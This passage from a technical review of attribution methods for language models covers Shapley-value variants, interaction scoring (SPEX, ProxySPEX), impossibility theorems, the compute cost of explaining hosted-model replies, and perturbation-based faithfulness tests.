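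Plain Shapley satisfies the null-player property only in a limited sense. Naudot and colleagues prove that a part scores zero if all its measured contributions are zero. When replies are random, those contributions will rarely all be zero, even for a part the model ignores. For example, suppose a prompt has only one part, and the value is 0 or 1 with equal probability whether or not that part is included. The part then gets a nonzero score half the time, although it has no effect.

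We can restore all the properties by defining a coalition's value as an average over all the replies the model might give, weighted by their probability. Each coalition then has one value, so the theorem applies, and the true Shapley values sum to the value of the full prompt minus that of the empty one. In practice, a program has to estimate these values from a limited number of replies. If it averages 20 replies per coalition and reuses that average whenever the coalition appears, the scores sum exactly to the estimated difference between the full and empty prompts, but each score can still be wrong because of sampling noise.

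Cached Shapley does the same with a single reply per coalition. Its scores always sum to the required total, but they can differ between runs. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is.

Their proof that the sliding window violates efficiency and symmetry contains a mistake. For a game with four parts and a window of two, it gives scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. These scores are calculated with the parts outside the window removed, but the paper's algorithm keeps those parts in the prompt, which gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2.

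The conclusion is still correct, and a simpler game shows it. In this game, a prompt is worth 1 if it contains exactly $a$, $b$ and $c$, and 0 otherwise. The windows {a, b} and {b, c} always keep $d$ in the prompt, so all their values and scores are 0. The window {c, d} keeps $a$ and $b$, so $c$ gets 1/2 and $d$ gets -1/2. After averaging, $a$ has 0 and $c$ has 1/4, although they play identical roles. The four scores sum to -1/4, while the full prompt is worth 0.

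Naudot and colleagues also ran the variants on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. They gave the model a patient's symptoms from a public dataset and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was one part, and a coalition's value was the similarity in meaning between the reply to those symptoms alone and the reply to the full list. They compared each variant's scores with those of plain Shapley. Cached Shapley agreed with it most steadily as the number of symptoms changed, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of three was in between.

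This suggests that caching does little harm for short prompts at a low temperature. But the reference scores were noisy, and the experiment did not measure how far the sum of the scores was from the total it should equal.

### Either fact or both facts

Even exact SHAP values have limits. Suppose a prompt states two facts, A and B, and the score is 1 if the model gives a certain answer and 0 otherwise. Either fact may be enough for the model to give that answer, or it may need both.

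| | Either fact is enough | Both facts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Value with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Value with B only | 1 | 0 |
| Value with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley scores of A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out scores of A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The Shapley scores are identical in both cases, yet deleting fact A changes nothing in one and loses the answer in the other. More samples would not help, because these scores are exact. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, although its scores again don't sum to the total.

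What the Shapley scores leave out is the interaction between the facts:

$$v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between two facts is -1 when either one is enough and +1 when both are necessary. In the earlier example, the interaction between "capital" and "France" is 3.

### Scoring combinations of inputs

Extensions of the Shapley value, such as Faith-Shap and the Shapley–Taylor index, score pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs as well as single inputs. The number of groups makes this difficult, since 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that existing benchmarks for these methods stop at about 20 inputs. Their method, Spectral Explainer (SPEX), handles about 1,000.

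The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" illustrates the need to score words jointly. Single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores for the sentence's positive sentiment. But masking "never" turns the sentiment negative, so the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

SPEX describes the value function as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set of inputs $T$:

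$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

In the two-fact example, the individual coefficients of A and B are both -1/4, whether either fact is enough or both are necessary. The coefficient of the pair is -1/4 in the first case and +1/4 in the second, so it distinguishes the two cases, which the Shapley scores cannot do.

There are $2^n$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. It chooses which inputs to mask using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering a message from a noisy signal. This lets it find the large coefficients without testing every group. If many coefficients matter, the method can fail.

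Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, using a DistilBERT classifier, and on two question-answering datasets, using Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. On long texts, SPEX did up to 20% better than single-input methods. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary.

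SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that when a large group of interacting inputs matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In 20 examples from two tasks, more than 80% of the subgroups formed by dropping one input from an important group were also important.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random maskings and trains decision trees to predict the output from the mask. It then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the sparse linear regression that ContextCite also uses. Removing the inputs it selected also changed the output over 20% more.

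SHAP did much worse on this kind of test. Butler and colleagues report an $R^2$ below 0, which means that SHAP's scores predicted the outputs less well than always guessing the average would have. Correct Shapley values can give this result, because they have to match the total for the full prompt but don't have to predict the outputs for prompts with half the words missing. Suppose three words are worth 1 together and any fewer are worth 0. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding up the scores predicts 2/3 for any two of the words, when the true value is 0. In this example $R^2$ is about -0.9.

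Interaction scores can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model was wrong 92.1% of the time, rejecting the statement that one should not pull the lever. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction involving both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues think the model may be responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but they used one prompt and did not test the explanation.

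A list of 200 coefficients is also hard to read, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand is slow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations in the question-answering test were a flat list. Agreement with them shows that SPEX found relevant text, but not that it correctly identified how the pieces combine.

Scoring groups of features at least addresses a mathematical limit of scoring them individually. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that group scores can represent some very simple functions, with just one group of correlated features, that single-feature scores cannot.

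### Predicting what a change would do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that two common readings of attribution scores are unreliable: that a positive score means more of the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means the feature doesn't matter.

Their theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's score to decide between two claims about a model near a particular input, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the claim. The theorem states that

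$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 1/2 for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. First, the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

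The feature must also be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. The models considered must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

When a model has only one feature, the feature's score is the output at its actual value minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual value is 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and keeps rising beyond that. Another model's output rises from 0 to 1.2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 when the feature is 1. The feature's score is 1 in both models, even though increasing the feature slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

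Such models might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution score had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

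SHAP scores still divide the difference from the baseline as promised, and for linear models they also predict the effect of a change, so the theorem doesn't show that they are random or wrong. Gradients reliably predict the effects of sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs. In an example with ten features and a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

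The theorem's conditions don't hold for prompts when absence means deletion, because each token is then either present or absent, and the question of what deletion would do concerns the baseline itself. But the two-fact example shows that a Shapley score of 1/2 can go with a deletion effect of either 0 or 1.

If absence means replacing a word with another, there are many possible replacements. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. A score for "Palm Coast" relative to "Seattle" may therefore provide no information about what would happen with "Chicago". One can find out in a single run by putting "Chicago" in the prompt and measuring the probability of the original answer.

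### Interventional and conditional removal

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives simple examples where exact SHAP values conflict with human intuition. Such conflicts can arise because the two common ways to define a coalition's value measure different things.

Interventional removal, which includes deletion and masking, replaces the absent inputs without regard to those that remain. Conditional removal replaces them with values that are likely given the remaining inputs. Lundberg and Lee define a coalition's worth conditionally, as the expected output given the known features. For text, ReAGent's predicted replacement words come close to conditional removal.

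Suppose a prompt contains "Paris, France" and the model's answer depends only on "Paris". The value is 1 if the altered prompt contains "Paris" and 0 if it does not. With interventional removal, "Paris" scores 1 and "France" scores 0. Suppose instead that conditional removal always restores "Paris" when "France" is still in the prompt, and inserts another city when both words are gone. Either word is enough to get the answer, so each scores 1/2, although the model never uses "France".

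The null-player property still holds here, because "France" helps to predict the missing word and so contributes to the conditional game. The property guarantees a score of zero only for inputs that add nothing to the chosen game, and an input the model ignores may still add something. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two further papers showing that conditional SHAP can give large scores to completely irrelevant features.

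Interventional removal is therefore the better choice for finding out which words the model uses, but it creates unnatural inputs, such as a sentence that mentions France after a gap. Conditional removal keeps the text natural, but its scores mix the model's behaviour with correlations in the language.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Correlated inputs cause another problem when people expect an explanation to hold for more than one model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of such features can't always have these three properties at once:

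- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- Complete: it ranks every pair of features, without ties. (This has nothing to do with scores summing to a total.)

Suppose a lender trains a model twice on the same data, where income and debt ratio are closely correlated. The first model relies more on income, and the second relies more on debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. The argument uses nothing specific to Shapley values, so it applies to every attribution method that ranks the two features in opposite orders for the two models.

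Correlated features usually reverse order like this only if they are also about equally important. In one set of loan data, the authors found three correlated groups but no unstable pairs. Still, 52 of the 77 public tabular datasets they surveyed had at least one correlated pair whose order differed in more than 10% of 20 retrained models. They recommend averaging the scores over about 25 models and reporting ties.

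Conditional SHAP also produces an unstable ranking when correlated features have equal effects. The ranking becomes stable if the effects differ enough, but it is unclear how large the difference has to be. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one of the paper's experiments and never flipped in another.

The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for one reply from one chat model, because that ranking doesn't need to hold for a retrained version. The theorem becomes relevant when a provider updates the model or a company fine-tunes its own copy. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. Of the neighbouring word pairs, 14.5% changed order in more than 10% of the models. The pair "not" and "bad" changed order in 40% of the models. Caraker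 and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns attention weights rather than Shapley values.

### Axioms as a check on explanations

The Shapley properties still have value despite these results. Chen and Guo (2026) argue in *Shapley in Context* that axioms are useful because they let people test an attribution method in cases where they know what a sensible explanation would look like. If the method gives sensible explanations there, people have more reason to trust it in cases they can't check.

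Chen and Guo study models that classify financial text and propose axioms based on knowledge of the field. One axiom, individual monotonicity, requires a word's score to be non-negative if replacing the baseline word with it never lowers the model's output, whatever the other words are. Shapley values satisfy this axiom because each is an average of these changes in output, with positive weights.

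One example uses FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial text, and the sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter." The output is the probability of positive sentiment minus that of negative sentiment. It is about 0.94 for this sentence and about -0.04 for the baseline sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year."

| Phrase in the sentence | Phrase in the baseline | Shapley score |
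|---|---|---|
| strong | nothing | 0.95 |
| earnings | financial statement | 0.05 |
| for this quarter | for this year | -0.02 |

The scores sum to 0.98, the full difference between the two sentences, and "strong" gets nearly all of it, as a reader would expect. Chen and Guo prefer Shapley values to Integrated Gradients here because word embeddings may not preserve relations such as "strong" being more positive than "weak".

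The axiom can rule out methods that give "strong" a negative score in such a sentence, but leave-one-out satisfies it as well as Shapley values do, because the leave-one-out score is one of the changes that the Shapley value averages. The axiom's condition is also hard to meet. "Strong" makes a sentence about earnings more positive, but it may do the opposite in a sentence about headwinds, and then the axiom doesn't apply.

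For generated text, the theorem still holds if the value is the log-probability of the original answer, but it is harder to know what scores to expect. Most people agree that "strong" should make a sentence about earnings more positive, but few could say which words of a prompt should make a particular three-paragraph reply more likely.

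## What token attribution costs to compute

A method that alters the prompt has to run the model on every altered version. The compute needed for an explanation therefore depends on how many versions there are, how long they are, and whether the model has to generate a new answer for each.

### Calls for a 1,000-token prompt

Exact Shapley values for 1,000 tokens would take $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) runs of the model. Permutation sampling adds the tokens one at a time in a random order, which takes about 1,000 runs per order, or 100,000 runs for 100 orders. If a placeholder replaces each absent token, every altered prompt is still 1,000 tokens long, so the model processes about 100 million tokens. Deleting the absent tokens halves this total, because the average altered prompt then contains half as many tokens.

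At standard input prices, the 100 million tokens needed to explain one reply cost $400 on Claude Opus 5.5 and $1,000 on Claude Fable 5.1, excluding output. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached input on Opus 5.5, which is 5% of the standard price, so standard input costs $4 per million. The same calculation gives $10 per million for Fable 5.1.

The table shows what several methods cost at the Opus 5.5 price, assuming that the prompt contains 40 sentences and that every call processes all 1,000 tokens.

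| Method | Parts scored | Calls | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | $400 |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | 40 sentences | 4,000 | $16 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 tokens | 1,001 | $4 |
| Leave-one-out | 40 sentences | 41 | $0.16 |
| ContextCite | 40 sentences | 32 | $0.13 |

Gradient methods don't appear in the table because they need the model's weights. They take between one and a few hundred forward and backward passes, regardless of prompt length.

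In permutation sampling over tokens, the number of input tokens processed grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt needs more calls and each call includes more text. For a 10,000-token prompt, sampling 100 orders would take a million calls and 10 billion input tokens, which would cost $40,000. Halving the random error in a score takes four times as many calls, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders.

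*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that computing Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred model calls. That estimate is realistic for a short question or a prompt divided into a few large parts. With 1,000 separate tokens, 200 calls would get only a fifth of the way through adding them one at a time in a single random order.

### Scoring the old answer or generating a new one

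With fixed-output scoring, a longer answer doesn't require more calls. The model already has all the answer's tokens, so it can compute their log-probabilities in parallel in one pass. A longer answer does make each pass longer. In the 1,000-token example, a 300-token answer adds 30% to the text the model processes.

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* computes scores for one reply token at a time, which takes more model calls than necessary. For an eight-token question and a six-token reply, exact scores would take 6 × 256 = 1,536 calls. If each call scores the complete reply instead, 256 calls produce the same 48 scores.

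If the model returns only text, it has to generate a new answer to each altered prompt, one token at a time, and providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. According to eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At these prices, 100,000 calls with 1,000-token prompts and 300-token answers cost $500 for input and $750 for output, a total of $1,250, compared with 1.25 cents for the original reply.

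Reasoning models cost more because the output price also applies to the tokens they generate while thinking. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, that adds $5,000 and brings the total to $6,250. If the provider hides the reasoning, the user can't avoid this cost by reusing the original reasoning, because they don't have its text. Replies also vary at random, and averaging 20 of them for each altered prompt would multiply the bill by 20. Anthropic's batch service halves the bill for users who can wait for the results, charging $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens for Opus 5.

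TextGenSHAP, a 2023 method for long documents, reduces the time spent generating answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that it builds on speculative decoding, in which a model checks a guessed continuation instead of generating every token from scratch. Many altered prompts lead to an answer the model has already given, so earlier answers make good guesses. The model checks all the tokens of a guess in one pass and generates text only from the first point where its output differs from the guess. If the model always picks its most likely token, this gives the same answer as ordinary generation.

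TextGenSHAP also changes the value function, treating each altered prompt as a vote for the answer it produces. It scores documents before it scores the words in them. Together, these changes reportedly reduced the time to compute token scores from hours to minutes, and document scores to seconds. But the method doesn't help customers of a text-only API, who pay for every new answer, because they can't get the output probabilities it needs or change how the provider's software generates text.

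### Reusing computation

Altered prompts share most of their text, but a program can reuse the internal vectors it stored for one prompt in another only up to the first token where the two differ. This is because the vectors at each position in an autoregressive transformer depend on all the tokens before it. If a 1,000-token prompt is altered by removing one token, the program has to recompute nearly everything when that token is the fifth, but can reuse nearly everything when it is the last.

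For leave-one-out, these cases average out to a saving of about half. If the context has $|C|$ parts of $T$ tokens each and the model has $P$ parameters, *AttriBoT* estimates the number of arithmetic operations as

$$2PT|C|(|C|-1)\ \text{without caching},\qquad PT|C|(|C|-1)\ \text{with caching}.$$

In practice, caching made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast in *AttriBoT*'s experiments, rather than twice as fast. The scores with and without caching differed only slightly, because of rounding.

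Permutation sampling can also save about half the computation, because each new prompt differs from the previous one by a single token, which is on average halfway through the prompt. The program has to process the prompts within each order one after another to get this saving, but it can process different orders in parallel. Methods that draw unrelated combinations save much less. ContextCite, for example, keeps each sentence with probability one half, so on average only one sentence comes before the first gap.

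Commercial caching helps most when every altered prompt begins with the same long text. If a 5,000-token system prompt stays the same across 1,000 calls, processing it costs a total of $20 at Opus 5.5's standard price, but about $1 with caching. The savings are much smaller for the text being explained, which comes after the system prompt.

### Scoring large parts first

We can avoid most model calls by computing detailed scores only for the parts of the prompt that seem to matter. In MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues first score whole sentences, rescale the scores to run from -1 to 1, and select up to $k$ of the highest-scored sentences above a threshold. They then divide these sentences into phrases or words and compute scores again, leaving the other sentences whole.

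Suppose our 1,000-token prompt has 40 sentences of 25 words each. Leave-one-out takes 41 calls to score the sentences. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words gives us 75 words and 37 whole sentences, or 112 parts. At about four calls per part, the second round takes roughly 450 calls. The whole search takes about 490 calls and costs about $2 for input on Opus 5.5, compared with $400 for permutation sampling over all the tokens.

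*AttriBoT* does something similar for leave-one-out. It scores paragraphs, removes all but the highest-scored ones from the context and then scores the remaining sentences. With ten paragraphs of five sentences each, the first round takes ten passes over 45 sentences. If the program keeps two paragraphs, the second round takes ten passes over nine sentences. The model processes 540 sentences in total, while ordinary leave-one-out would process 50 × 49 = 2,450, so the search is about 4.5 times as fast.

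This works if a paragraph's score is a good guide to the scores of its sentences. *AttriBoT* tested this assumption with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA. The score from removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores.

The search can still miss a fact that appears in two paragraphs. Leave-one-out may give both paragraphs low scores in the first round, in which case the program never examines their sentences. Computing Shapley values in the second round would not help, because the program has already excluded both paragraphs. In *AttriBoT*'s version, the second round also scores sentences in a shortened context, which may affect the model differently from the original.

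### Limiting which parts disappear together

MExGen can also save calls by ignoring most combinations. Its L-SHAP method, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted from earlier work, considers only combinations of a part with its neighbours. For part $s$, let $N_s$ be the parts at most $M$ places away, and let $K$ be the largest number of neighbours to remove at once. The score is

$$\xi_s=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A\subseteq N_s,\ |A|\le K}\binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1}\bigl[S_{-A}-S_{-(A\cup\{s\})}\bigr].$$

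Here $S_{-A}$ is the value of the prompt without the parts in $A$. Each bracket measures the effect of removing $s$ when some of its neighbours are already missing. Everything outside the neighbourhood stays in the prompt.

For their smaller models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues set both $M$ and $K$ to 2. This takes about nine calls per part, because neighbouring parts share many altered prompts. For larger models, they reduced $M$ to 1, which takes about four calls per part. In both cases, the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

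In the capital of France example, L-SHAP misses the interaction between "capital" and "France" if the neighbourhood is too small. The players were "capital", "of" and "France". With $M=2$ and $K=2$, each word's neighbourhood includes both of the others, and L-SHAP gives the exact Shapley values, 2.5 for "capital" and 5.5 for "France". With $M=1$ and $K=1$, "capital" and "France" are no longer neighbours because "of" is between them. L-SHAP never removes both together, so it gives the leave-one-out scores, 4 and 7. In a long prompt, related facts are often much further apart than these two words.

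MExGen's other method, C-LIME, fits a linear model as LIME does, but it removes at most two or three parts of the input at once and uses about five to ten model calls per part. LIME normally uses thousands of calls, even when the input has few parts.

These savings did not seem to make the scores less useful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave SHAP's Partition explainer at least as many calls as their own methods, L-SHAP and C-LIME. They measured how much the output changed when they removed the highest-scored text, up to 20% of the tokens. L-SHAP and C-LIME did better than the Partition explainer in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

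Leave-one-out with the same coarse-to-fine search did nearly as well as L-SHAP and C-LIME. With Llama-3-8B on XSUM, a dataset of news articles to summarize, it scored 22.1, against 22.2 for L-SHAP and 22.4 for C-LIME. The extra calls for combinations brought little benefit on this test. The test may favour leave-one-out somewhat, because both start from the full prompt and remove only a small part of it.

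### Letting a model choose what to test

Using a smaller model can also reduce computation. *AttriBoT* takes the answer from a large model and uses a small one to measure how probable that answer is under each altered prompt. If the small model has a tenth of the parameters, each pass takes about a tenth of the computation. On HotpotQA, scores from Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

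The small model can also select sentences for the large model to check. In *AttriBoT*, the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of those with exceptionally high scores under the large model. Combining a small model with caching and the paragraph search made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. Computing the scores then took about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer.

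HotpotQA comes with human annotations of the relevant sentences. With the 300-fold speed-up, agreement with these annotations fell by only about 10%, measured by mean average precision, which is higher when the relevant sentences rank near the top. But *AttriBoT* found that its shortcuts agreed better with the annotations than with the large model's leave-one-out scores. This suggests that a small model is better at finding the sentences that should support an answer than those the large model used. The difference matters most when someone wants to know why the large model made a mistake, because the small model may not have misread the same sentence.

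The experiments also left out the longest contexts, because exact leave-one-out scores would have taken too much computation. The contexts averaged 1,249 tokens for HotpotQA and 4,116 for the longest of the three datasets. The shortcuts' accuracy is therefore least certain for very long prompts, where users need them most.

Alternatively, the model under study can suggest where to look. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, test this idea with a method called Ellmer. The task is to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as two listings for one camera. Ellmer works in four steps:

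1. Ask the model for its answer and its own importance scores, using three differently worded prompts.
2. Collect the highest-scored words from each response and keep those that appear most often, normally five.
3. If the total score of these words is below a threshold, add more words.
4. Run an ordinary attribution method that alters only the selected words.

Ellmer bases its final scores on observed changes in the model's answer, so a mistaken self-explanation can misdirect the search but can't directly set a score. But if all three responses omit an important word, Ellmer never tests it.

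Teofili and colleagues tested Ellmer with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. They report a cost reduction of up to an order of magnitude in the abstract, and one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens in the results section. The explanations were almost as good as those from the full search, which had a small but statistically significant advantage.

Ellmer's search methods select words without computing Shapley values, but the same selection would make those values practical to compute, since five words form only 32 combinations. The approach might not work for long replies, however. In these experiments the answer was always yes or no, and a few words, such as a model number, often determined it. In a three-paragraph summary, different sentences depend on different parts of the source, so five words would probably miss most of those parts.

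### How far cost explains low use

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes computation as a larger obstacle than missing log-probabilities. For hosted models, the two problems are hard to separate because, without log-probabilities, every altered prompt requires generating a new answer. Token-level Shapley values for a long prompt can then cost thousands of dollars, which few people would pay to explain one reply.

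But investigating a single bad reply can cost much less. Removing each of 40 sentences in turn from a 1,000-token prompt takes 41 calls, including one with the full prompt. With Opus 5 writing a new 300-token answer each time, this costs about 51 cents. Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call raises the cost to about $2.56, and averaging the results over 20 replies for each version raises it to about $51. That is a lot to spend on a casual question, but little for a company trying to find out why its chatbot gave a customer false information.

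Cost better explains why companies don't compute such scores for every reply. Even the 41-call version costs about 41 times as much as the reply. Companies that run open-weight models could avoid most of this expense, since *AttriBoT*'s fastest version takes much less time than generating the answer, and attention-based scores can take even less.

The computation required can therefore explain why token-level SHAP is rarely used on long prompts and with hosted reasoning models. It doesn't explain why developers would also skip sentence-level scores when they investigate a single failure, or fast approximations when they have the model's weights. If they do, they must doubt that the scores are accurate or useful, or have a better tool.

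## Automated tests of faithfulness

An attribution method is faithful if its scores match what drives the model's output. For a real prompt nobody knows the correct scores, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In most tests, they remove the parts of the input that a method scored highest and measure how much the output changes. In others, they add a fact the model needs for its answer to the prompt and check whether the method gives that fact a high score. These tests need no human judges, so they can cover thousands of prompts.

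### Perturbation curves

A perturbation curve plots the change in the output as input parts are removed one by one, from the highest score to the lowest. If the method has found the parts that matter, the curve rises steeply at the start. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number.

In the capital of France example, the log-probability of "Paris" was -1 with the full prompt, -8 without "France", -5 without "capital" and -9 without either. Removing "of" had no effect. The table gives the total drop for three orders of removal, and the area under the straight lines joining the points, starting from zero.

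| Order of removal | After one word | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France", "capital", "of" | 7 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| "capital", "France", "of" | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| "of", "capital", "France" | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Shapley values, leave-one-out and LIME all rank "France" first and "of" last, so all three get the best possible area. They give "France" scores of 5.5, 7 and 6, but the curve depends only on the order. It therefore can't show whether the scores add up to the right total, which is the main advantage of Shapley values over leave-one-out.

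Leave-one-out and Shapley values can produce different curves when the prompt repeats a fact. Suppose sentences A and B each contain the answer and sentence C is irrelevant. Leave-one-out scores all three at zero, so the test might remove A, then C, then B, and the answer survives until the third removal. Shapley values rank A and B above C, so the test removes those two first and the answer disappears after the second removal.

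Two related measures compare the full prompt $x$ with a set $r$ of its highest-scored parts:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid r).$$

Here $y$ is the original output. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing $r$ should make $y$ much less probable. Sufficiency in this form should be low, because $r$ alone should keep $y$ about as probable as before. If $r$ is "France", removing it lowers the probability of "Paris" from 37% to 0.03%, so comprehensiveness is about as high as it can be. But if we keep "France" and remove "capital", the probability is only 0.7%, so "France" does badly on sufficiency. No single word would do well on both measures, since the model needs both "France" and "capital".

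### MExGen and Partition SHAP

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran the most informative removal test of SHAP on generated text, comparing SHAP's Partition explainer with the three attribution methods in their MExGen framework. They tested summarization on two sets of news articles, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, using DistilBART, Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters) and Llama-3-8B. They tested question answering on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, using Flan-T5-Large and Llama-3-8B. Each combination of dataset and model had 500 or 1,000 examples.

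The table gives the area under the perturbation curve up to the point where 20% of the tokens are gone. Higher is better.

| Dataset | Model | Partition SHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
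| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

Numbers from different rows are not always comparable. For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, the curve shows the fall in log-probability. Flan-UL2 and Llama-3 ran behind an API that returned only text, so their curves show the fall in similarity between the new and original answers.

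Partition SHAP beats the other methods only for Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, and even there the other methods' curves are higher for the first 5% of tokens. But these results are weak evidence against Shapley values. L-SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, improves on leave-one-out by a median of only about 3%, and in one row it does slightly worse. Leave-one-out doesn't use Shapley values, and it beats Partition SHAP in the same seven rows. The three winning methods all divide the text into sentences and then into phrases or words, while Partition SHAP uses spans of tokens that can begin or end in the middle of a phrase. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from how the methods divide the text. L-SHAP might also gain more over leave-one-out if it could combine distant parts of the prompt, as ProxySPEX does.

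Two further results suggest that methods tend to do better when they resemble the test. On XSUM with DistilBART, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran Captum's version of LIME with the same text units and number of model calls as C-LIME, and C-LIME did clearly better. C-LIME removes only a few parts at a time, as the test does, whereas ordinary LIME often removes many. They also varied the measure of change. A method generally did best when it computed its scores with the test's own measure, although scores from log-probabilities did well on every measure.

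### Three methods and their own benchmarks

Removing a token entirely treats the tenth most important word and the eleventh as opposites if the cut falls between them. To test the whole set of scores, Zhao and Shan adapted a softer kind of removal to text generation. It sets parts of each token's embedding to zero at random, with a probability that depends on the token's score. They measure the change in the next-token probabilities by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

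$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_w\bigl(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{q_w}\bigr)^2}.$$

Let $P$ be the original distribution and $P_0$ the distribution when all embeddings are zero. $P_{\text{removed}}$ is the result when high-scored tokens are the most likely to lose information, and $P_{\text{kept}}$ the result when they are the most likely to keep it. Then

$$\text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H(P,P_{\text{removed}})}{H(P,P_0)},\qquad \text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\;H(P,P_0)-H(P,P_{\text{kept}})\bigr)}{H(P,P_0)}.$$

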